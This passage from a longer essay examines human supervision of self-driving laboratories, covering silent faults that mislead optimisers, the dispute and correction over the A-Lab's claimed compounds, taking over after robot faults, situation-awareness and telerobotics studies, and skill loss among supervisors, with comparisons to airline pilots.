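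Like *AEGIS*, *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes completing an action from obtaining a valid experiment. A spectrometer, for instance, may return data from the wrong target. In the paper, validity depends on whether the evidence answers the intended question under known conditions. The paper is about laboratories in orbit, which are hard to inspect in person, but an SDL running unattended at night is in much the same situation.

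By that standard a negative result is valid, because the experiment tested the recipe fairly and the recipe failed. An invalid result carries no information about the recipe, even though its number in the table may be the same. The optimiser should use the negative result and discard the invalid one, but it receives only the number.

Here is an invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An SDL is comparing two sets of reaction conditions. Condition A truly yields 80% and condition B truly yields 65%. The SDL runs each of them twice and ranks them by average yield. In one of the A runs, the needle draws air instead of reagent, so no reaction takes place. The instrument correctly finds no product, and the software records a yield of 0%. The averages are then

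$$\bar{y}_A = \frac{80 + 0}{2} = 40\% \qquad\qquad \bar{y}_B = \frac{65 + 65}{2} = 65\%$$

The optimiser moves to B and spends the rest of the campaign refining it. The laboratory loses 15 percentage points of yield, but every display looks normal. The pump's log shows all commands as completed, the table has no gaps, and the yield even rises a little as the optimiser adjusts B.

More runs of A would raise its average, but A needs five good runs to offset the bad one and overtake B (400 divided by 6 is about 67). It has had only one, and an optimiser that ranks B higher has no basis for scheduling the other four.

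Real optimisers are often more sophisticated than this. One that models noise might treat the gap between 80% and 0% as uncertainty about A, and test A again. A person who saw both values, instead of just the average, would probably want to know what had happened. But a campaign that tries to cover as many conditions as possible may run each one only once. If the only run of A is the one that failed, the record contains a 0% and no second result to compare it with.

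How suspicious should a supervisor be of a single zero? Let $q$ be the share of conditions that truly yield nothing, and let $p$ be the chance that a transfer fails silently. The chance that the zero conceals a condition that works is

$$P(\text{works} \mid 0) = \frac{p(1-q)}{q + p(1-q)}$$

Suppose that 5% of transfers fail. In unfamiliar chemistry, where perhaps 20% of conditions yield nothing, the chance that a zero is false is about 17%, so the supervisor should mostly believe the zero. In a familiar reaction, where only 2% of conditions yield nothing, the chance is about 71%, and the supervisor should mostly doubt it. Only $q$ differs between the two cases, and estimating it takes someone who knows the chemistry.

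Repeating the run helps a good deal. In the familiar reaction, a second zero cuts the chance that A works from 71% to 11%. But this assumes that the two transfers fail independently. If the reagent bottle is empty, the second run will also give zero, and the supervisor will wrongly become more confident that A does not work.

A yield of zero is at least easy to notice. If a bubble had instead cut the yield of a single A run from 80% to 60%, the optimiser would still have ranked B above A, and nobody would have had a reason to check that run.

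### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The main problem in the best-known dispute over an SDL's results was how software interpreted the measurements. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days. The targets were crystals that calculations predicted would be stable or nearly stable. Software proposed recipes for each target based on published syntheses. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. The A-Lab tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37% of them produced their target.

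In X-ray diffraction, an instrument directs X-rays at a powder and records how strongly they scatter at each angle. The regular spacing of atoms in a crystal produces peaks at certain angles, and the pattern of peaks helps identify the compound. However, different structures can give nearly the same pattern, and a powder that contains several compounds gives all their patterns at once. Chemists test an identification using Rietveld refinement. They calculate the pattern that a proposed structure should give, adjust details of the model until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible, and examine the remaining differences.

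The A-Lab automated all of this. Two machine-learning models estimated which compounds a powder contained and in what proportions, and an automated Rietveld refinement then confirmed their answer. The team had no measured diffraction patterns for the targets, so the software compared each powder's pattern with one simulated from the target's computed structure. The A-Lab stopped working on a target if it made up more than half of the product, and otherwise could try another recipe. A mistaken identification could therefore end the search for a compound that the laboratory had never made.

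People also did some of the chemistry. Slow reactions had hindered 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make. Chemists often deal with slow reactions by regrinding the powder and heating it again, but the A-Lab's algorithm did not have this option. Team members reground the failed products by hand, heated them to higher temperatures and reported two more targets, Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂ and Mg₃NiO₄, which brought the total to 43.

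### The critics' reanalysis

The A-Lab paper came out on 29 November 2023. Less than six weeks later, Leeman, Liu, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues posted a critical preprint, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). In the journal version, which followed in March, they examined all 43 claimed compounds. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of these as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the product. The critics found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 successes.

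| Error | Number of the 36 affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the metal atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is correct, but the compound is already known | 3 |

Most of the errors involve disorder. In an ordered crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, each metal has its own positions, whereas in a disordered one the two metals share positions at random. The Materials Project, the database behind the A-Lab's predictions, lists only ordered structures, because the usual calculations cannot easily represent a position that is three-quarters magnesium. Software that starts from such a database will look for an ordered compound even when the furnace has produced a disordered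 one.

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds made with human help, is a good example of how an expert reads a pattern. The predicted ordered structure should give a peak near 21.1 degrees, and the measured pattern has none. Otherwise the pattern matches the structure of rock salt, which magnesium oxide and nickel oxide share. The repeating unit of that structure is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a mixture of the two its width varies roughly in proportion to the composition. In the A-Lab's sample it was 4.203 ångströms, so nickel should occupy a share

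$$x = \frac{4.214 - 4.203}{4.214 - 4.172} \approx 0.26$$

of the metal positions, close to the one in four that the ingredients would give. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the powder was a disordered mixture of the two oxides, a material that chemists have studied for many years.

The critics sometimes relied on knowledge that diffraction patterns don't contain. The fit for KMn₃O₆ missed some major peaks. The critics also knew that a related, already familiar compound forms when potassium permanganate decomposes above 800 °C, and the A-Lab's recipe had included heating to 1,000 °C. They thought five other claimed compounds were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used. One of the five contains tin and antimony, which X-rays can hardly distinguish, so even a perfect fit could not have shown whether those atoms were ordered.

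Leeman and colleagues argue that no value of the fit statistics reported by refinement software is enough to show that a model is even approximately right. A missing peak and a slightly wrong peak shape can worsen these statistics by the same amount, although the missing peak may mean that the whole model is wrong. A tiny peak may also be decisive in one study and irrelevant in another. They also object that the A-Lab team had not considered whether known disordered compounds would explain the patterns as well as the targets did. Similarly, to judge whether a zero yield means that the recipe failed, a supervisor has to consider what else could have produced it.

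By the critics' count, the A-Lab made at most three of its 58 targets, or 5%, and none of the three was new. A weakness in their evidence is that they did not have the original measurements and reconstructed them from published figures. Their software had trouble picking out the green data points, so they added the plotted fit to the plotted mismatch instead. They admit that the process was far from ideal and do not claim that their fits are definitive.

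### The correction

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report re-analysing the diffraction patterns by hand. They confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. The total fell from 41 to 40 because one compound had been in the training data by mistake. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The critics' 36 compounds were a different set, which included the two made with human help and left out the partial successes.

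The amended article is Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The title no longer includes the word "novel", the success rate is 63%, and the share of recipes that worked has fallen from 37% to 30%. A one-sentence summary under the abstract still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

According to the correction, readers could misinterpret the original claims of novelty, which meant only that the materials were new to the prediction platform. This fits part of the 2023 paper, which described the targets as "new to the lab" and explained that they were absent from the training data. But Szymanski and colleagues also stated in the same sentence that, to the best of their knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports. The correction therefore withdraws a claim about science as a whole, as well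 as an ambiguous word.

Szymanski and colleagues still count far more targets as made than Leeman and colleagues do, 36 of 57 against three of 58. The counts differ partly because the two groups define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it yields a partly disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues reject this because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, and because most of the disordered versions were already known. For many of the powders, the two groups could agree on what the A-Lab had made and still disagree on whether it had succeeded.

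The rest is a factual disagreement. The team reports that, in all 36 cases, only a model that includes the target fits the data satisfactorily. The critics judged half of the fits they examined to be very poor and thought several patterns matched known compounds better. The team had the advantage of the original data, but it was also checking its own work. Peer review of the re-analysis is some safeguard against bias, and the critics do not appear to have published a reply. The safest conclusion is that the A-Lab made many more of its targets than the critics allowed, although it discovered far less than its team first claimed.

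### Lost skill or unused skill?

Even by the team's own count, the automated analysis reported successes in four of 40 cases that the diffraction data could not establish. Neither the team nor *Nature*'s reviewers stopped these claims before publication. Skilled outsiders working from the published figures raised the problem within weeks.

This supports the case for expert checking, but it doesn't show that anyone had lost expertise. For the correction, the team went through the patterns by hand and identified the four inconclusive cases. This was easier than the original task because critics had by then told them what to look for, but it suggests that the team had at least some of the necessary skill in 2023 and did not use it fully. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, though a loose idea of what counts as a new compound would explain it equally well.

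A fairly cheap experiment, which nobody seems to have tried, could separate these explanations. Someone could give the 40 patterns to chemists with varying experience of refinement by hand, sometimes with the software's verdict and sometimes without. If the less practised chemists missed more errors even without the verdict, that would support the worry about skill. If chemists at every level missed more errors when they saw the verdict, that would point to undue trust in the software.

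The opinion piece by da Silva and colleagues, which applied Bainbridge's argument to the A-Lab, is an unreliable guide to the dispute. It mentions the correction but omits its main result, the 36 confirmed compounds. Its success story is about a laboratory where people checked the candidates before anyone announced a discovery. The reference for that story pairs the A-Lab paper's title with the identifier of an unrelated article about a language-model hackathon, *14 examples of how LLMs can transform materials science and chemistry* (Jablonka, Ai and Al-Feghali, 2023), so it doesn't identify a second laboratory. If da Silva and colleagues meant the A-Lab, they are wrong about when the checking happened, because the manual re-analysis described in the correction came after publication.

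Leeman and colleagues point out that if human analysis is the slowest step, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one. If a careful refinement took an hour, which is only a guess, checking all of the A-Lab's 21 recipes a day by hand would have occupied between three and four full-time chemists. One person could have checked just the two or three successes claimed each day, but would have missed any compound that the A-Lab had made and failed to identify.

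## Taking over from the robot

Once somebody notices a fault, the supervisor has to act. Most takeovers presumably begin with a stopping fault, since nobody has a reason to step in when a fault is silent.

### From the alarm to the restart

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a robot arm is moving 24 vials, one at a time, from a dispenser to a heated stirring plate. At three in the morning it drops the fifteenth. A sensor detects that the gripper is empty, and the software stops the arm and sends a message to the supervisor, who reads it at seven.

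The operator taking over first has to learn the state of the run. The log lists the commands the software issued, so she can work out, for example, that 14 vials should be on the plate and nine should still be waiting. She also has to check where things physically are, because a log of commands is an imperfect guide. To do this, she needs to know the layout and the protocol, and have some idea of what the optimiser was testing.

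Then she decides whether to stop anything else. The arm has halted, but the plate is still heating and stirring the vials, some of which may have had hours more heat than the protocol called for. Whether she should switch it off depends on the mixture, since some can cool and be warmed again without harm, while others will form a solid that does not redissolve.

Finding the cause is harder. The gripper's rubber may have worn smooth, a new batch of vials may be slightly too narrow, somebody may have knocked the rack, or the glass may be wet. If it is wet because the dispenser leaks, earlier vials probably received too little reagent too, which would make their results wrong even though they set off no alarm. The diagnosis affects how much of the record she can trust. She needs to know the machine, its recent history and how a leak would affect the reaction to diagnose the fault.

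The repair may only involve picking up the vial, wiping the deck and replacing a seal. But it has to be precise, because a rack that she puts back a few millimetres out of place could cause another fault.

She must also decide which samples and data to keep. Keeping a spoiled sample gives the optimiser a false result to learn from, while discarding good samples wastes the work that went into them. If she discards samples more readily when their results disappoint her, she biases the optimiser towards what she already believed.

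Before restarting, she has to make the software's record of the deck match the deck itself, or the arm may try to put a vial where there already is one. She can continue with the old queue of experiments or rerun the optimiser on the corrected table to choose the next ones. Either way, she would be wise to watch the first few transfers.

Bench experience helps the supervisor most in judging whether the chemistry can wait and which samples to keep, and it helps somewhat with the diagnosis. The rest of the takeover depends mainly on knowing this particular machine, which she can learn by working with it. So if supervisors lose their bench skills, those two judgments should suffer much more than the tasks that depend on knowing the machine.

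### Working storage

Bainbridge noticed that people who controlled a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were building up what she called working storage, which holds predictions and decisions about the process that will be useful later, including what the operator plans to do next, rather than raw readings. People called in to deal with an emergency lack the working storage that they would have built up by controlling the process, so if they have to act quickly, they have only minimal information to go on.

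A chemist working by hand also has working storage. She may know that the solvent bottle is nearly empty and that the sample in the third flask was slow to dissolve, and she may already have decided to repeat that sample the next day. She can use all this without writing it down. The supervisor who reads a message at seven has no such picture of the night's run.

An SDL does store some of the equivalent information. A supervisor can look up the statistical model's predictions about untested recipes and the queue of upcoming experiments, which is an advantage over having to reconstruct somebody else's plans from a page of readings. But the model doesn't estimate how worn the pump is, and a supervisor taking over is more likely to need that than a prediction about a recipe.

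Losing working storage is different from losing a skill. Even an expert chemist has no working storage for a run that took place while she slept, but she can rebuild it in half an hour or perhaps a morning. Skills decay much more slowly, and recovering them takes practice. A slow or clumsy takeover is therefore weak evidence of skill decay unless the supervisor had time to catch up first.

### Experiments on situation awareness

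Working storage is close to what psychologists later studied as situation awareness. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions. They varied how much control people kept. When the expert system failed, people took longer to decide in the conditions where their situation awareness had been low, and leaving people more control reduced the loss of awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had moved from active to passive processing, looking at answers instead of working them out.

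Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, divided a task more finely, into monitoring a screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned these functions to the person, the computer or both, in ten combinations from fully manual to fully automatic. Thirty students tried to eliminate coloured boxes of different sizes before they reached the centre of the screen. There were too many boxes to eliminate every one, so the students needed a strategy.

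Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random, and the student had to work by hand for one minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. This tests situation awareness better than asking people how aware they feel.

While the automation worked, the students got through the most boxes when they devised the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when they devised strategies with the computer, which Kaber and Endsley thought might have overloaded them. It made no significant difference whether the student or the computer chose among the options.

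The results after a failure are more relevant to a takeover. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which seems to describe the same experiment, reports that people recovered less well if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. Yet their situation awareness was higher when the computer made the decisions. So people were not always best prepared to take over in the conditions where they understood the task best. The trials lasted only ten minutes, so forgotten skill is unlikely to explain the poor recovery.

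An SDL automates both the decisions and the actions. If the result applied to laboratories, a scientist who chose every experiment but never handled a sample would still be badly prepared to step in, even though she might feel thoroughly involved. That is a large inference, because the study tested students on a task of eliminating boxes. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the few systematic studies of how the degree of automation affects people as having "somewhat mixed results".

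Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) nevertheless describes a general "automation conundrum", in which adding autonomy to a system and making it more reliable lowers people's situation awareness and makes them less likely to be able to take over when needed. She had in mind cars, aircraft and similar systems, where a person may have seconds to respond. The experiments with navigation and coloured boxes likewise tested people soon after a failure. A laboratory supervisor who has all morning can read the log, inspect the deck and telephone a colleague, so low awareness at the moment of the alarm might delay the work by an hour and do no other harm.

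### Stopping and stabilising

Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific with a gradually failing engine. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilot didn't know. When the autopilot could no longer cope, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. (They date this to 1989 and name the airline as Air China, but the details resemble a China Airlines flight of 1985.) An optimiser can hide a failing pump in much the same way, but the crew, unlike laboratory staff, couldn't halt the machine while they worked out what was wrong.

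This is probably the best reason to doubt that the research on pilots applies to laboratories. Where the automatic shutdown that Bainbridge preferred is not simple and cheap, her advice depended on how much time there is:

- If the process can be left for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
- If it fails within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. If nobody can provide one and the costs of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.
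- For failures in between, operators can buy time with responses they have practised until they are automatic, which needs frequent practice.

Interrupting much of what SDLs do seems to cause little harm. When a rack of cold powders jams at the A-Lab, for example, the powders will be unchanged in the morning, so nobody has to react quickly or know the current state of the run.

However, a reaction continues after the robot stops. If the enzyme platform stops just after adding the glucose, the plate reader will have missed the period it was meant to measure by the time somebody restarts the machine. The laboratory loses at most 16 cheap mixtures, but interrupting other experiments can cost more or be dangerous.

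Reactions that give off heat are the clearest case. Suppose a pump is slowly adding a reagent to a cooled, stirred flask. If the stirring fails and the pump continues, unreacted reagent builds up and may later react all at once. If none of the heat escapes, the temperature rises by

$$\Delta T = \frac{q\,c}{s}$$

where $q$ is the heat released per mole of reagent, $c$ is the amount of unreacted reagent per litre, and $s$ is the heat needed to warm a litre of the mixture by one degree. With 100 kilojoules per mole, one mole per litre and 1.6 kilojoules per litre per degree, which are plausible values for an organic solvent, the rise is just over 60 °C. Starting from room temperature, that is enough to boil methanol or acetone. The safe response is to stop the pump while keeping the cooling on and, if possible, the stirring. A button that cuts all the power would do the wrong thing. Small volumes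 lose heat quickly, so this matters much less in a well plate than in a large flask.

Some materials change while the robot is stopped. The review of SDLs for soft matter lists mixtures that gel too early among the causes of failure, and a halt gives a mixture more time to set inside the tubing. A brief fault elsewhere in the machine could then block a dispenser. Volk and Abolhasani give the example of a stock solution that spoils after a day. If the robot stopped on Friday evening, such a solution could be unusable by Monday.

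Air-sensitive samples may be safe for days inside a glovebox, a sealed chamber with gloves built into its wall, as long as the inert gas supply keeps running. If the gas supply has failed, stopping the robot won't protect them. A sample in an open vial may also look the same after it has partly reacted with air, which makes it harder to decide what to keep.

Living cultures keep growing while the robot is paused. Bacteria that double every 30 minutes multiply 64-fold in three hours, provided their nutrients last. A sample meant to show how a young culture responds to a drug would by then be crowded, and the optimiser would receive a measurement of the crowded culture instead. Chilling the plate would slow the growth, but somebody has to know whether the cells tolerate it.

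These cases are based on ordinary chemistry and biology rather than incident reports, and nobody seems to have counted how many SDL experiments are expensive or dangerous to interrupt. In most of them, though, a chemist could specify a safe way to stop before the run began, such as keeping the cooling on, flushing the tubing or chilling the plate. Experts could then make the decision during planning, when there is time to ask people, rather than in the middle of the night. This doesn't help if the fault disables the safe stop, for instance if the cooling pump breaks. A laboratory that runs reactions it cannot safely stop in that situation is in much the same position as the process plants Bainbridge described.

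The main difference from taking over an aircraft is that a lab supervisor has more time. She can use it to work out what has happened in the run, but it doesn't give her knowledge she never had. If she can't tell a leaking dispenser from a worn gripper, she may replace the gripper's rubber when the dispenser is at fault, restart the run and collect more bad data.

### Steering the arm by hand

*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of a takeover directly. The researchers, working mostly at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had people repair simulated SDL faults by steering a robot arm. The arm had six joints, a gripper and a wrist camera that sent live video to a screen. Participants controlled it with a 3D mouse, which has a knob that the user pushes, tilts and twists. With such a system,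 a supervisor can deal with a spill or a dropped vial without reaching into the machine.

The first part of the study compared two control schemes. In the coupled scheme, the knob moved the gripper in three directions and rotated it about three axes. The decoupled scheme moved two of the rotations to separate keys, so that people were less likely to tilt the gripper by accident while moving it in a straight line. Six men with little experience of steering robots, and none of this system, made 86 attempts, half with each scheme. An attempt failed if the arm collided with something, overextended, left its workspace or pushed hard enough to trigger its force protection.

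| Simulated fault | Attempts | What participants had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted transfer | 28 | Finish moving a vial to another holder | 71% coupled, 86% decoupled |
| Missing vial holder | 30 | Identify what was missing, fetch it and put it in place | 6% higher when decoupled |
| Dropped vial | 28 | Tilt the gripper, pick up the vial and deliver it | 22% higher when decoupled |
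| All three | 86 | | 70.5% coupled, 80.4% decoupled |

If the increases in the rows are all in percentage points, the overall gain should be about 14 points, but Wu and colleagues report 9.9. Some of the figures may be relative increases, or the overall rates may be averages across participants. In any case, with 43 attempts per scheme, a gap of 10 points would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the two schemes were equally good.

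The evidence on speed is better. Successful repairs took 25.6 seconds less on average with the decoupled scheme (95% confidence interval 14.2 to 36.6 seconds). The reported p-value, 0.031, is the lowest that the exact version of the test can give with six people, which implies that all six were faster. So the design of the controls seems to matter. But even with the decoupled scheme, about one attempt in five failed, and some of these failures could have damaged a real laboratory.

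In the second part, eight people made 12 attempts each, using the decoupled scheme. They had to steer round obstacles until a marker on the video screen lined up with a physical marker on the platform, with no fault to repair this time. Fewer than half of the first two attempts succeeded, and participants said they had concentrated on speed and avoiding collisions. Over the next four they became more cautious and more successful, and on the sixth attempt everyone succeeded.

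Most of the early failures came from overextending the arm or steering it into a singularity, a pose in which it can no longer move in some direction. Near a singularity, a small movement of the gripper may require a very large movement of the joints. Engineers can measure how close an arm is to one with the condition number

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ describe how far the gripper moves, for a given joint movement, in its easiest and hardest directions. Wu and colleagues treat a value above about 100 as a warning. They calculated it only afterwards, so participants had to learn from experience which poses to avoid. A chemist's years at the bench would not have taught this, because human arms have different limits.

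The participants learned quickly. Successful attempts without guidance took 77 seconds on average, so six attempts come to roughly eight minutes at the controls. All eight participants succeeded on the sixth attempt, but that could have been partly luck. If each had a 70% chance of success, all eight would still succeed about one time in 17.

Failures also returned on the seventh attempt, just after the researchers had demonstrated two routes to the target and asked participants to copy each in turn. One route was direct, and the other was about twice as long but broke the movement into simpler stages and kept the arm clear of the vial holder. Wu and colleagues suggest that people were adjusting to a new strategy and may have focused more on copying the route than on avoiding risk. Over three attempts at each route, participants succeeded in 67% of attempts with the direct one and 76% with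 the longer one, compared with 64% over the six unguided attempts. Successful guided attempts took about 40 seconds, roughly half as long as before. Because everyone did the unguided attempts first, the study can't separate the effect of guidance from that of practice.

People who had just mastered a movement failed again at the seventh attempt, when the instructions changed but the target stayed the same. They recovered within a few more attempts. The setback matters for takeovers because real faults rarely repeat exactly, and a supervisor holding the only vial of a sample may not get those extra attempts.

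In a final demonstration, an operator used the arm to clean up a simulated chemical spill, tidy glassware, dispose of sharp waste and wipe a to-do list off a whiteboard. This shows that one arm can do a wide range of tasks, but without a success rate, it doesn't show how reliably people could complete them with it.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they had few participants, mostly novices, and that they simplified the faults. They also did not test whether people kept the skill over weeks or months. For steering a robot arm, the study is still moderately good evidence against the idea that recovery skills always depend on long experience of routine work. A supervisor who forgot how to steer the arm could perhaps relearn it quickly.

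The participants had little diagnosis to do. The researchers chose the faults and decided in advance what would count as fixing them, and the hardest diagnosis any participant faced was spotting a missing vial holder. People with this training could probably have put the vial dropped at three in the morning back on the plate after a few tries, but they would have had no reason to wonder why the glass was wet or to suspect a problem with the other 14 vials.

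## How supervisors lose practice, or never get it

A supervisor who wonders why the glass is wet, and then doubts the other 14 vials, has probably seen a leak spoil samples before. In a self-driving laboratory, she gets that experience mainly when something goes wrong, so how much she gets depends on how often the machine fails.

### How reliability sets the amount of practice

*Accelerating Discovery in Natural Science Laboratories with AI and Robotics* (Cooper, Courtney and colleagues, 2025), a report on a 2024 robotics workshop in Yokohama, gives the example of a workflow with 20 operations. If each operation succeeds 99% of the time, only 82% of runs would succeed.

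In general, a run succeeds with probability $r^n$, where $n$ is the number of operations and $r$ is the success rate of each. Suppose that the laboratory does $R$ runs a day and that $S$ supervisors take equal turns on duty. Then the average number of days between faults for each supervisor is

$$T = \frac{S}{R\,(1 - r^n)} \approx \frac{S}{R\,n\,(1 - r)}$$

where the approximation holds if faults are rare. If engineers make every operation ten times less likely to fail, each supervisor gets about a tenth of the practice. The table shows the results for 20 operations and ten runs a day.

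| Success rate of each operation | Runs without a fault | Average time between faults | Average time for each of four supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 13 hours | 2 days |
| 99.9% | 98% | 5 days | 20 days |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 50 days | 200 days |

These are averages. If faults arrive at random, about one gap in six in the bottom right-hand corner would last more than a year.

The calculation assumes that every fault stops the run and that the laboratory still completes ten runs a day. It also assumes that faults are independent, which they often aren't. A worn gripper may drop vials for a week before somebody replaces it. Whoever is on duty that week gets a lot of nearly identical practice, and everyone else waits longer for practice. Silent faults give no practice unless somebody finds them.

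An SDL in the top row, with nearly two faults a day, would probably qualify for Bainbridge's exception for plants with frequent alarms. But Cooper and colleagues want very low failure rates for each part of a workflow, as will anyone who has paid for an SDL. As engineers lower these rates, supervisors will see fewer faults, as in the lower rows of the table.

Larger facilities give supervisors more practice with faults. A facility that does 100 runs a day with the same four supervisors would give each of them a fault every 20 days, even at 99.99%. Cooper and colleagues hope that laboratory automation will not depend on massive, centralised facilities, because they want many groups to be able to take part. That is a good reason to spread SDLs widely, but supervisors in a small group with one reliable machine would get much less practice than those at a large centre.

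Most faults, such as a jammed rack, teach little chemistry anyway. If one stoppage in ten needs a chemical decision, such as whether a mixture that sat on a hot plate for hours is still usable, each supervisor in the top row would make one about every three weeks. In the bottom row, each would make one every five and a half years, which is longer than many doctoral students stay. The one in ten is a guess, but even if it were one in two, a supervisor in the bottom row would make a chemical decision only about once a year. A chemist at the bench probably makes several a day.

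People also learn more from such decisions when they find out whether they were right. A supervisor who discards a doubtful vial will never know whether it was still good.

### Forgetting a skill and never learning it

A supervisor who has forgotten a skill and one who never learned it may make the same mistake, but researchers would need different tests to detect the two problems. They would measure decay by testing the same chemists before they moved to supervising an SDL and again later. To find skills that were never acquired, they would compare people at the same career stage who had trained with and without an SDL. A few days of refresher practice would help distinguish the two problems, since people usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it. Nobody appears to have published either test for SDL supervisors.

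Bainbridge's automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and an academic group could lose such skills quickly. If its doctoral students stay for four years and it automates its routine syntheses today, then in four years none of its students will have learned those syntheses by hand there. The professor may remain for another 20 years, but many professors stopped doing bench work long before their groups had robots, so SDLs did not cause the decay in their skills. The new problem would be the lack of manual practice among the students and junior researchers who answer the alarms.

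In *AI and the PI*, an essay published this October, the Milan-based computational biophysicist Toni Giorgino (2026) describes what those students could miss. A PI, or principal investigator, is the head of a research group. He writes that a research project produces both a tangible output, such as a program or a paper, and a researcher with better judgement. Two students can now write similar papers and come away with very different abilities.

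Giorgino thinks that researchers develop ideas and scientific taste partly by doing the work themselves. They learn which simple-looking tasks are hard, which controls are most informative, and which attractive directions fail. He calls the execution that AI displaces "part of the apprenticeship for original work". Junior researchers are in the worst position because they are less able to recognise bad output, and AI takes over the work that would have taught them how. He thinks group heads can also lose skill if habitual delegation reduces their contact with methods and data, and he cites Bainbridge for the general problem.

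His essay is about generative AI in small computational groups, where the execution is mostly coding and analysis. The argument may apply even more strongly to an SDL. A student can read code that an AI wrote and easily run it again, but she can't go back and watch a reaction that a robot ran overnight unless somebody filmed it.

However, the essay is opinion based on one scientist's experience, and Giorgino says that his views are provisional and need empirical evaluation. He also writes that routine inconvenience deserves automation, so he isn't claiming that all effort is educational. A student probably learns nothing from her hundredth identical dilution, so an SDL could remove most of the repetition in her day while removing much less of the learning, especially if she did the first few dilutions by hand.

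### Airline pilots

Aviation has better evidence. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained until they were proficient at instrument flying, then stopped flying for four months. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at the mental part of the job, which includes recalling procedures, working out where the aircraft is and recognising abnormal situations.

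Airline pilots fly often but leave much of the work to automation. To test how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flight hours, including 623 in the previous year. A second pilot in the cockpit carried out tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

The pilots had kept most of their handling skills. All 16 had once trained extensively in flying without an autopilot or a flight director, the system that shows a pilot how to move the controls. Only two still practised this even sometimes. When the pilots had to fly an arrival this way, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8% when the automation flew, though the difference was not statistically significant.

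Pilots made the most speed errors when they had only part of the automation. In missed approaches, where a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, pilots who flew by hand with the flight director and automatic throttles on missed 38% of their assigned speeds. When the flight director was also off, they missed only 6%. A loss of manual flying skill can't easily explain that result, because the pilots did better with less help.

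Navigation went much worse. The researchers switched off the computer that normally tracks the route, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune a beacon and 15 could fly to one without difficulty, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers were looking for. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

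The last part of the experiment most resembled supervising an SDL. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three failures.

| Failure | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
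| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. All five pilots who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who checked them. When the airspeed readings failed and the controls first shook to warn of a stall, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Pilots who had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instruments in their regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures.

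Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about, roughly every two minutes. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), though with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers think pilots who let their minds wander while the automation works may be losing skills they would keep by following along. This is plausible, but inattentive pilots might also navigate badly for other reasons.

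The study has a more basic weakness as evidence of decay, because it had no earlier scores from these pilots on the same tests and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Casner and colleagues infer forgetting because the pilots remembered having good training. That is reasonable for navigation, since all 16 reported it. But three of the 16 did not report considerable training in puzzling instrument readings, so those three may never have acquired the skill.

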